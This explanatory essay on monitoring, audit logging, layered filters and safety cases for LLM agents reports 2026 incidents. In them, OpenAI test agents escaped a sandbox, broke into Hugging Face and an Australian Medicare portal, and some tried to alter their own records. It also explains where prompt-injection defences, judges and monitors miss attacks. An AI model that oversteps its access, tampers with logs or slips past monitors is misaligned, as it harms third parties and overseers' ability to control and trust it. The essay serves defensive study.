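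The Hugging Face case partly supports the two authors, who wrote before OpenAI had identified its agents as the intruders. OpenAI had monitoring tools, on-call staff and considerable expertise, and it still let the tests continue. But money for more monitoring wouldn't have been enough to fix the 27 June decision, because the company also needed a rule about when to stop and someone with the authority to apply it.

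IT leaders may overestimate their ability to respond to rogue agents. In a survey by WanAware, a monitoring vendor, cited by IT Brew, nine in ten said they could root out such agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the effects within minutes. The vendor benefits from such a finding, and the survey records only what people believe about their own companies. Still, the gap between the two answers is some evidence of the false confidence that critics of security theatre describe.

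Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the monitoring to the risk. An agent that summarises meetings needs less scrutiny than one that checks loan applications. They cite Anthropic's second-generation jailbreak filters, which run the compute-heavy check only on suspicious cases. They also note that network engineers often record only one data packet in 1,000.

Random sampling is poorly suited to catching rare harm. If a company recorded one action in 1,000 at random, it would have only about a 1% chance of recording any of the day's ten harmful actions. Sampling can reveal a change in the overall volume or pattern of activity, but a company that wants to catch a single bad payment needs to run at least a simple check on every payment.

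OpenAI's data suggest that operators could direct the expensive checks better by watching more closely any agent that has worked for a long time without success. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. Focusing on such agents would make a larger share of the analysts' alerts real, because misbehaviour is more common among them. The pattern comes from tests of hacking with an unusually persistent model, and nobody has shown that it holds for agents that handle email or loan applications.

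Some engineers would rather limit what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that sandboxes and similar limits matter, but argue that they protect only against failures that someone has predicted. OpenAI's sandbox, for example, failed through flaws that nobody had known about. Their argument is weaker when a single action does the harm. A company can't rely on a monitor to prevent an irreversible payment or the release of private data, because the alert will come after the money or the data has gone.

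## What is a log worth when the run cannot be repeated?

When a monitor's alert comes too late, the operator still has to find out what happened, whom it affected and how to prevent a repeat. Programmers can often investigate ordinary software with a log that records little, because they can run the program again and watch it fail. An LLM program may not fail the same way again, so investigators need a log that records much more.

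### Replay and record

Suppose a billing program charges a customer twice. If the program is deterministic, a programmer can reproduce the mistake on a test machine by running the same version with the same inputs, and inspect each step. The log needs to contain only the inputs, since the program will regenerate everything else. After fixing the program, the programmer can run the same inputs again to check that the mistake is gone.

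Suppose the email assistant pays $180 to an account that the user doesn't recognise. An investigator who gives the same model the same text may see it propose a good payment, which proves very little about the original run. If the rerun produces the wrong payment, it shows that the model can make that mistake, but the original payment may still have had another cause.

Reruns give the operator a rough failure rate, such as four wrong payments in 100 runs, and a way to check whether a change to the instructions lowers it. The investigator still needs the original output to find out what happened on the day.

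Storing that output also makes part of the run repeatable. The rest of the assistant's cycle is ordinary software, so the investigator can give copies of the harness and the gate the recorded tool call, the clock time and the running totals they used, and step through their decisions. An operator who runs a model in a deterministic mode could regenerate the model's output too, and a mismatch with the log would suggest that some entry was wrong or missing. Customers of a commercial model usually can't do this, and the provider may have withdrawn the version by the time anyone complains.

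### Seven entries for one payment

The assistant in this dispute has a gate that checks only the $200 limit. A usable log of the run would contain the following:

| Log entry | In the disputed run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The dated version, the temperature and the list of tools | Which model made the choice, and had anyone just changed it? |
| Full context | The standing instructions, the user's request and every email the assistant opened | What did the user ask for, and what did strangers' text add? |
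| Sampled output | The model's written reasoning and its tool call | What did the model propose? |
| Tool arguments and results | $180 to an account ending in 4471, and the bank's confirmation | What did the harness send, and what did the bank do? |
| Gate's decision | Allowed, because 180 ≤ 200, with the version of the rule | Did a control check the payment, and on what grounds? |
| Identity used | A credential that belongs to the assistant alone | Did the assistant pay, or did the user or an intruder? |
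| State of outside systems | The emails in the mailbox and the day's earlier payments at that moment | What was true then that may have changed since? |

The bank statement shows the same $180 whatever went wrong, but the log can help identify the cause. If the bill in the context has an account number ending in 4471, the model copied it correctly and the bill was probably a forgery. If the bill has 4417 and the tool call has 4471, the model swapped two digits. If the bill and the tool call both have 4417 but the bank's confirmation has 4471, the fault is in the harness or at the bank. The state of the mailbox might also show that the genuine bill hadn't arrived yet, so the assistant had only the forgery. Each cause needs a different fix, and a different party may have to refund the money.

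The identity entry is easy to overlook. If the assistant logs in with the user's password, neither the bank nor anyone who later reads the bank's records can tell the assistant's payments from the user's.

The log has to contain the text that the model actually received at each step, because in long runs some harnesses replace old text with a shorter summary. If the user wrote "don't pay anyone new" on Monday and the summary left it out, the model no longer had that instruction on Friday. If it then paid someone new, a log of only the original conversation would make it look as if the model had ignored the user.

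### Asking the model why

A user who spots the payment will probably ask the assistant to explain it. The model generates its answer as new output, from whatever text it has at that point. If the conversation still includes the run, the answer may identify the right email, which is a helpful lead, but nothing ensures that the explanation matches the computation that produced the payment. In a fresh conversation, the model doesn't have the earlier text and may still produce a plausible explanation.

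The wording of the question can change the agent's answer. For example, asking "Did a forged email trick you?" makes a yes more likely. An injected instruction that is still in the context can distort the explanation just as it distorted the payment, and the agent may give a different explanation if asked again. This unreliability is also why Anthropic withholds an agent's explanations from the judge in auto mode.

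Reasoning that the model wrote before the payment is better evidence than an explanation it gave afterwards, because the reasoning could have influenced the decision. But it may still leave out what matters, especially if the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look good. An investigator should check both the reasoning and the explanation against the tool calls and the bank's records.

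### How records go missing

A log can omit an action, as Toyoda and colleagues found when they compared controls' logs with activity in the kernel. A program may also be able to alter its own records, which some of OpenAI's agents tried to do during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The harness should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't reach.

Even complete records may be split among several companies. In the disputed payment, the model's provider may have the output, the assistant's operator the tool calls, the mail company the forged bill and the bank the transfer. Each may delete its records on a different date. Unless all four use a common reference for the run, the investigator has to match their entries by amount and time, and their clocks may not be synchronized. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording which model a program called, which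 tools it used and what data it accessed. They want the format to include privacy rules from the start, covering who may read a record and how long its holder keeps it.

Storage costs depend on how the operator records the context. The harness sends the model the whole text again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, a log that stores the full text each time will contain

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens

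If a run has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, logging the full context at every step takes 10.1 million tokens. Logging only the additions takes 200,000, about a fiftieth as much, and loses nothing as long as the log also saves a new copy of the context whenever the harness shortens it.

Reading the records can also be expensive. OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review data related to its agents' attacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026).

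A detailed log is also a privacy risk. The assistant's log includes every email it has opened, so a thief who stole the log could read those emails without breaking into the mailbox. Companies that buy access to a model face this problem on a larger scale. CDO Magazine reports that, according to OpenAI, some recent deployments of advanced models required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring, which can conflict with those customers' promises to the people they serve.

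OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes an alternative in which automated checks examine content that stays in encrypted storage under the customer's control. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. This protects the content, but OpenAI would need the customer to keep the evidence and hand it over before it could reconstruct a disputed run.

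### The files that Copilot opened

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. When it opens a file for an employee, the company's audit log should name that file. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on the log in July 2025 when he discovered by accident that the file's name was sometimes missing. He reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a small change in how the user phrased a request was enough to cause the omission.

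Korman calls the resulting log "empty". *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, a site run by specialists in the software, says more exactly that Copilot could use the file without the audit event capturing the file's name. For an investigator who wants to know who read the redundancy list, that is much the same as an empty log. There was no second entry to check, because the audit log by design doesn't also record Copilot's reading of a file as an ordinary access by the user.

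Korman reported the fault on 4 July. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, and Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important", one level below "critical". It declined to assign a CVE number, the public reference that security staff use to track known flaws, on the grounds that the fix would install itself and customers had nothing to do. On 14 August it told Korman that it didn't plan to inform customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

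Microsoft's reasoning works for the software but not for the old records, because an update can't add file names that the log never captured. A customer who knows about the gap can treat the log from before the fix with caution, but one who doesn't may take a missing name as proof that nobody opened the file. Some customers rely on the log in lawsuits or to show that they have protected medical data. Korman says that any organisation with Copilot licences "probably" has a wrong log. He gives no count of missing names, and customers can't easily produce one.

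### Chained records

Operators can make a log harder to falsify by making it append-only, which means new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted. This helps protect the log from the agent, but an administrator or an intruder with enough access may be able to turn the restriction off.

Cryptographic chaining makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, a public calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good one, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a fingerprint *h*ᵢ computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

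*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Suppose the log has 500 entries and the disputed payment is entry 212. If someone changes $180 to $18, the entry no longer matches *h*₂₁₂. Correcting *h*₂₁₂ makes *h*₂₁₃ wrong, and so on through *h*₅₀₀.

But a computer can recalculate all 289 fingerprints in a fraction of a second, so a chain stored entirely on one machine gives little protection against whoever controls that machine. Regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as the customer or an auditor, provides that protection. Anyone who has the true *h*₅₀₀ can detect the altered payment. They can also tell if someone has cut off the last 20 entries, even though the shorter chain would otherwise look intact.

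In the late 1990s, Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for machines that an intruder might later take over. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then uses an irreversible calculation to make a new key from the old one, and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon can forge entries from then on, but can't change earlier entries without being detected.

None of this proves that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness wrote an entry for every action. If Microsoft had chained Copilot's audit log, the events without file names would still have passed every check. The chain establishes the order of the entries, but it establishes their times only if an outside party timestamps the fingerprints.

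Chaining makes it harder to delete private data, because removing an old email from the log breaks the chain. The usual solution is to chain only the fingerprints and store the text separately, so the operator can delete the text without breaking the chain. Someone could still recover a short text, such as an account number, by computing the fingerprint of every possible number. To prevent this, the operator adds random characters to each text before computing its fingerprint, and deletes them with the text.

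### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered the break-in from its own records nearly eight weeks later. The case tests how well stored records work when nobody notices the harm as it happens.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, and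 retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began that search because of the Hugging Face attack. Without the attack, OpenAI might never have read the record of the breach.

The records were detailed enough for OpenAI to tell the Australian government what the agent had done, which rerunning the agent could not have established. The agent had made the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. It had read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

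But for four more weeks, only OpenAI had this information. It said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for public tips about security flaws. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's main cyber-security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

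The government had not detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed it. In September, the government's knowledge of the breach came mostly from the company whose agent had caused it. A finding of "no evidence" of access to patients' records is only as reliable as the log behind it, and OpenAI had an interest in the answer. OpenAI did offer supporting evidence, and Australia's signals intelligence agency helped with a separate forensic investigation. The portal also held aggregate statistics and no individual medical files, which is an independent reason to believe the claim.

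Outsiders can sometimes find traces that the operator has missed. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found data on the open web with new details of what OpenAI's agents had done on US government sites, and took it to the company. But Transluce couldn't clearly attribute some of the other activity it found to OpenAI. A trace on a website may show what an agent did without showing who operated it. The operator is more likely to know whether the agent was theirs, so investigators need records from both the website and the operator.

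OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, and its review of old tests goes back to November 2025.

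### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), a developers' guide, lists three kinds of event that the log must cover: those that reveal a risk or a major modification, those that the provider needs for monitoring the product after sale, and those that help the organisation using the system to monitor its operation. Providers (Article 19) and the organisations that use the systems (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

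These rules don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that they were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

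The Act requires the logged events to be relevant to those three purposes, but it requires far less than the seven entries in the disputed payment. Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, whose logs must include the time of each use and the data that led to a match. For other systems, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It doesn't mention the model's full context or sampled output, and it doesn't require chained records. A provider might argue that "payment tool called, 14:02, success" is enough. The article doesn't settle that question, though technical standards or a court could.

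Under the Act, regulators can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons, but none of the three articles gives that right to a person who disputes a decision. An assistant that only pays household bills probably isn't high-risk in the first place.

Keeping logs for six months may be too short for harm that nobody notices. A company that deleted its records after six months could still have found the Medicare breach in August. But by the time of Kwon's testimony in October, it would have had nothing from before April, and OpenAI is searching back to the previous November. The log also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI had a usable record of the Medicare breach from the first day, but the government went without it for the last four of the twelve weeks because no one passed it on. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches, which would address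 that delay more directly than any rule about what to store.

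## Do several imperfect layers add up to real protection?

Every control described so far lets some harm through, but defenders of layered security argue that a harm has to get past all of them. How much protection the layers give together depends largely on whether they fail on the same cases. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this for AI agents.

### The case for layers

Safety engineers often compare defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this comparison to AI. It argues that no single technique makes a system safe enough, but that stacking several, each meant to be sufficient alone, can greatly reduce the chance of failure.

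Layers can also help against unknown flaws. An operator can't write a rule against a sandbox hole that nobody has found, but a monitor may detect the program after it escapes. This happened in OpenAI's breach of September 2026, when monitoring flagged an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from July's Hugging Face attack that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

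David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a more cautious case. Programmers can fix an ordinary "confused deputy", for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because he doesn't expect them to have such a fix. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and the impact of attacks, using four groups of measures:

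- **Awareness.** Developers, security teams and whoever is responsible for the risk should know that no product removes it.
- **Secure design.** Ordinary code should limit what the system can do. He puts more weight on this than on keeping hostile text away from the model.
- **Making attacks harder.** Developers can mark outside text as data, for example by enclosing it in tags.
- **Monitoring.** Operators should log enough to recognise suspicious activity.

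He concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of an LLM. He worries that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection. Companies built databases into their websites before most had protected them. Attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

Microsoft described its layers of defence in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (July 2025). It distinguishes "probabilistic" defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from "deterministic" ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

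| Layer | What it does | Lowers the odds or blocks by rule? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Instruct the model in ways designed to limit injection | Lowers the odds |
| Spotlighting | Marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | Lowers the odds |
| Prompt Shields | Screens outside text with a classifier trained on known attacks | Lowers the odds |
| Permissions and sensitivity labels | Restrict which of the company's files the assistant can use | Blocks by rule |
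| Blocks on known leaks | Stop certain links and images from carrying data to an outsider | Blocks by rule |
| User consent | Makes the user approve an action, such as sending a drafted email | Both: code enforces the pause, but the user may approve a bad action |

Microsoft prefers hard guarantees where it can get them, but says reliably detecting an injection is an unsolved research problem. It therefore designs its products so that a successful injection should not harm the customer. Microsoft sells several of these layers, and its post gives no miss rate for any of them.

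### The arithmetic of two layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Suppose the email assistant has two judges, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions, and the harness blocks an action if either judge objects. If the judges fail independently, 1% of harmful actions get past both (10% × 10%). If they fail on the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second judge adds nothing. If each catches everything the other misses, no harmful action gets past both.

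For cases in between, the answer depends on the correlation ρ between the two judges' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂,

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When each judge has a miss rate of 10%, their combined miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.4 therefore raises the combined rate from 1% to 4.6%, still less than half the rate of one judge.

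Adding layers can also block more legitimate actions by mistake. If either of two judges can block an action and each wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones, the pair blocks 5% when they make the same mistakes and 10% when their mistakes never overlap. Independent judges block 9.75%, or about 97 of 990 legitimate actions in a day, compared with about 50 for one judge. Ten independent layers would block 40% of legitimate actions, which limits how many an operator can add. *What Can Be Enforced?* derives similar limits for a gate that blocks when any one of several judges objects.

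Two layers together never miss more than the better one alone. If a fixed rule blocks every email to strangers, no data can leak that way, however badly the filter in front of it performs. But a layer doesn't help on a path it doesn't check. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths, and adding a gateway to the harness's own checks left ten of them uncovered, so the two layers together miss everything on those ten.

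The calculation also assumes that each layer examines the same action, but in a real stack one layer may change what the next receives. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that an assembled stack had more misses and more false refusals than estimates based on measuring each layer separately. The stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%.

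### Do judges fail on the same cases?

Two judges built on similar models often do fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four AI judges and a set of 174 text patterns on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. In these results, an action that a control refers to a person counts as caught:

| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
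|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet judges | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Fixed patterns and Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Fixed patterns and Claude Sonnet judge | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Adding the Haiku judge to the Opus judge halved the misses. Adding the patterns cut them by seven-eighths, even though the patterns alone missed more than Haiku alone.

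Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' separate rates. For Haiku and Opus, this gives ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. The patterns and the Opus judge come to about 2.1, slightly more than the 2 that independence predicts, though the difference could easily be chance.

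Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek judge, and its misses overlapped with those of the Claude and OpenAI judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses did with each other's.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem when models chose the better of two answers, a different task from blocking dangerous actions. They used ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, so together they provided as much statistical information as

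10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors with each other, with a correlation of just 0.07. Mixing them gave more independent evidence, but the majority verdict of the three strong models was still the most accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11.

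*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that the models make similar errors because they learned from much the same internet text, had similar training from human feedback and share a basic design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even specialised decision models made many of the same mistakes as LLMs when grading work against a rubric, possibly because both took the instructions too literally.

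Two judges with nothing else in common may also miss the same harmful actions because those actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the extra shared misses to difficulty, depending on how the study measured it. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in one test and found almost no change in the correlation among strong models. The cause remains unsettled, but an operator can still measure how often two judges fail together.

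Yang's results support mixing different kinds of control, but they don't show that a list of patterns is a strong defence. The patterns missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other areas that the default rules weren't written for. Every control missed most cases in another team's collection of risky commands, and the patterns' misses overlapped more with the judges'. Yang detected no correlation between the patterns and the judges in the main results, but couldn't prove that they were independent. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the controls, and Yang warns that someone who knows the patterns can write an action that none of them matches. A text pattern is deterministic, but it doesn't give the same guarantee as a payment cap, which holds however the model words its request.

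A layer can also score better on its own without making the whole system safer, so comparing products one at a time can mislead buyers. Yang added rules for cloud services to the patterns, which reduced their miss rate by a fifth. But the larger set caught nothing new when combined with any three of the judges, because those three already caught every relevant case.

A control's score can also leave out the work it passes to someone else. The OpenAI judge missed only 1.4% of the harmful actions if referring one to a person counts as catching it, but 9.8% if it doesn't. The true figure depends on how many of the referred actions people refuse. If they refused just 13.6%, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, the judge and reviewers together would miss about 8.7%. People who see only a few referrals might do better, but Yang had no human reviewers and couldn't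 test this.

### The comparison with spam filters, antivirus and firewalls

Defenders of AI filters want them judged in the same way as spam filters, antivirus programs and web application firewalls (which screen requests to a website for signs of attack). These tools are all imperfect, but companies still find them useful. Few people would call a spam filter theatre because some spam reaches the inbox, and no sensible person assumes that every message in the inbox is safe.

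The comparison works well for frequent harm that people can undo. If the email assistant would put 1,000 messages a year in the wrong folder, and two layers together catch 99% of these mistakes, the user has to move ten messages back. A spam filter's own errors are also easy to fix, since a wrongly blocked email usually waits in a spam folder. An AI filter on incoming mail could work the same way, though wrongly blocking a payment halfway through may be harder to fix.

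Layering works less well when an attacker needs only one success. If the assistant sends the user's tax records to a thief, catching 99 earlier attempts doesn't bring the records back. An attacker can also keep trying. If each message has a 10% chance of getting past a single layer, independent of the others, a thief needs seven messages for a better-than-even chance of success. If two layers together let through 1%, the thief needs 69, which is about ten times as many but still easy to send.

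The extra attempts matter more if the operator notices them. If the operator blocks the thief after ten messages, the chance of success is about 65% with one layer and under 10% with two. A monitor and a filter can therefore protect better together than either does alone. A thief who can practice on a private copy of the assistant avoids this problem, because the operator never sees the failed attempts.

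Microsoft compares its approach with protections that stop attackers from exploiting programming mistakes. One of them, address space layout randomisation, puts parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. An attacker who guesses wrong will often crash the program, which makes guessing slow and noticeable. A failed prompt injection, however, may produce only an ordinary email summary.

The older tools also usually supplement a better fix. A web firewall catches some SQL injection attempts, but a well-written site is safe from them without it. The email assistant has no such fix inside the model, but an operator can add one outside it by limiting payments and recipients. The filter then has much the same role as the firewall. If the filter is all that protects the bank account, comparing it with ordinary security tools overstates the protection it provides.

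### Do partial controls encourage operators to take more risks?

Even if this arithmetic is right, critics can object that people take more risks when they feel protected. Suppose an operator installs a filter that reduces successful thefts by 90%, then raises the assistant's payment limit from $200 to $5,000 because the filter seems reliable. Each remaining theft can take 25 times as much. If thieves take the maximum, the expected loss is 2.5 times what it was before the filter.

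A useful filter could plausibly make a system less safe if operators grant more permissions after installing it, but there is little direct evidence that this happens. No study the critics cite compares the permissions operators grant before and after installing a filter. Researchers could test this by giving a filter to a random half of a group of operators and comparing the access each half allows.

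The indirect evidence is mixed. David C says many security professionals he has spoken to wrongly assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which would lead them to expect a complete fix. This is evidence of false confidence, but it doesn't show how that confidence affects what people do. OpenAI's sandbox may have made close monitoring of models' reasoning seem unnecessary in research tests before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

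Many users take the risk even without a filter, including those who run Claude Code with its checks off. For them, the alternative to a partial control may be no control at all. Whether the critics are right therefore depends on who adopts a control and what access they would have granted without it. A miss rate measured on a fixed list of actions doesn't measure either.

The operator can avoid the problem by setting the payment limit before buying the filter. If a $200 loss is the most the user can bear, the limit should stay at $200 even after the filter performs well for a month.

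### What would turn layers into assurance?

Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within stated limits. An operator who simply adds more layers gets more protection, perhaps, but no evidence of how much. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray lists four things that every evaluation of a guardrail should report at a minimum. Applied to the email assistant, they would be useful in different ways:

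| What to report | What a reader could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The rule language, the outside facts the gate uses and the data it trusts | Whether the payment cap relies on anything the model can alter | Whether the rules cover every serious harm |
| The target miss rate and false-block rate, not just an overall score | How many legitimate emails the user loses to stop a given share of leaks | The rates on other kinds of mail |
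| Whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it, with the same tasks run with and without the gate | Whether blocks lead the agent to safer or more harmful actions | What it would do on tasks nobody ran |
| The examples used to set the threshold, why future cases should resemble them, and the allowance for attackers | Where a promised miss rate applies | Whether a better attacker could exceed the allowance |

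The last item is the hardest to supply, because tests can't show the most that any attack could do.

Yang would add that evaluators should test the assembled stack, since separate reports on each layer don't show how the layers' failures overlap. They should also state whether a referral to a person counts as a block, and record which model answered each call. In Yang's study, a model other than the one requested judged 50 of the 112 batches sent to the Opus judge. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. A company that didn't record the name could publish good results for a model it hadn't fully tested.

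*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For the email assistant, a safety case might claim that no stranger can receive more than $200 a day. The operator would then have to show that the gate adds up payments correctly, that every payment goes through it and that the model can't change the running total. A critic could challenge any of these steps, which is hard to do when a company says only that it has "multiple layers of protection".

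On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover containment, monitoring and training for good behaviour. OpenAI recommends records that agents can't alter, and alerts that automatically pause a run before it causes harm. It also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that would block further progress. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results are misleading evidence for a safety case.

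OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Each improved model may have new abilities, so evidence about the last model may not apply to the next. The September guidelines also did not cover deployment, but by November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before its staff could use a research model, and another before release. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September proposal might not be enough but would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

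A safety case makes a company state what it is relying on, but the evidence can still be wrong, and the company can still forget a step. Before the July attack, OpenAI might have written a convincing argument that its sandbox would contain the agents, since they got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

**Independent audits.** An outside auditor can check whether the evidence exists and supports the company's claims. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. OpenAI began a voluntary version on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Under the terms Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. They will assess whether training rewarded models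 for working against their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

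Even an audit with full access would cover only the systems and period the auditors examined. If Apollo found no attempts to evade controls in four months of records, a later model could still try to evade them. The audits also concern OpenAI's own models and safeguards, so a company that builds an email assistant on an audited model would still have to check whether its own payment gate works and whether the assistant can reach the bank without going through it.
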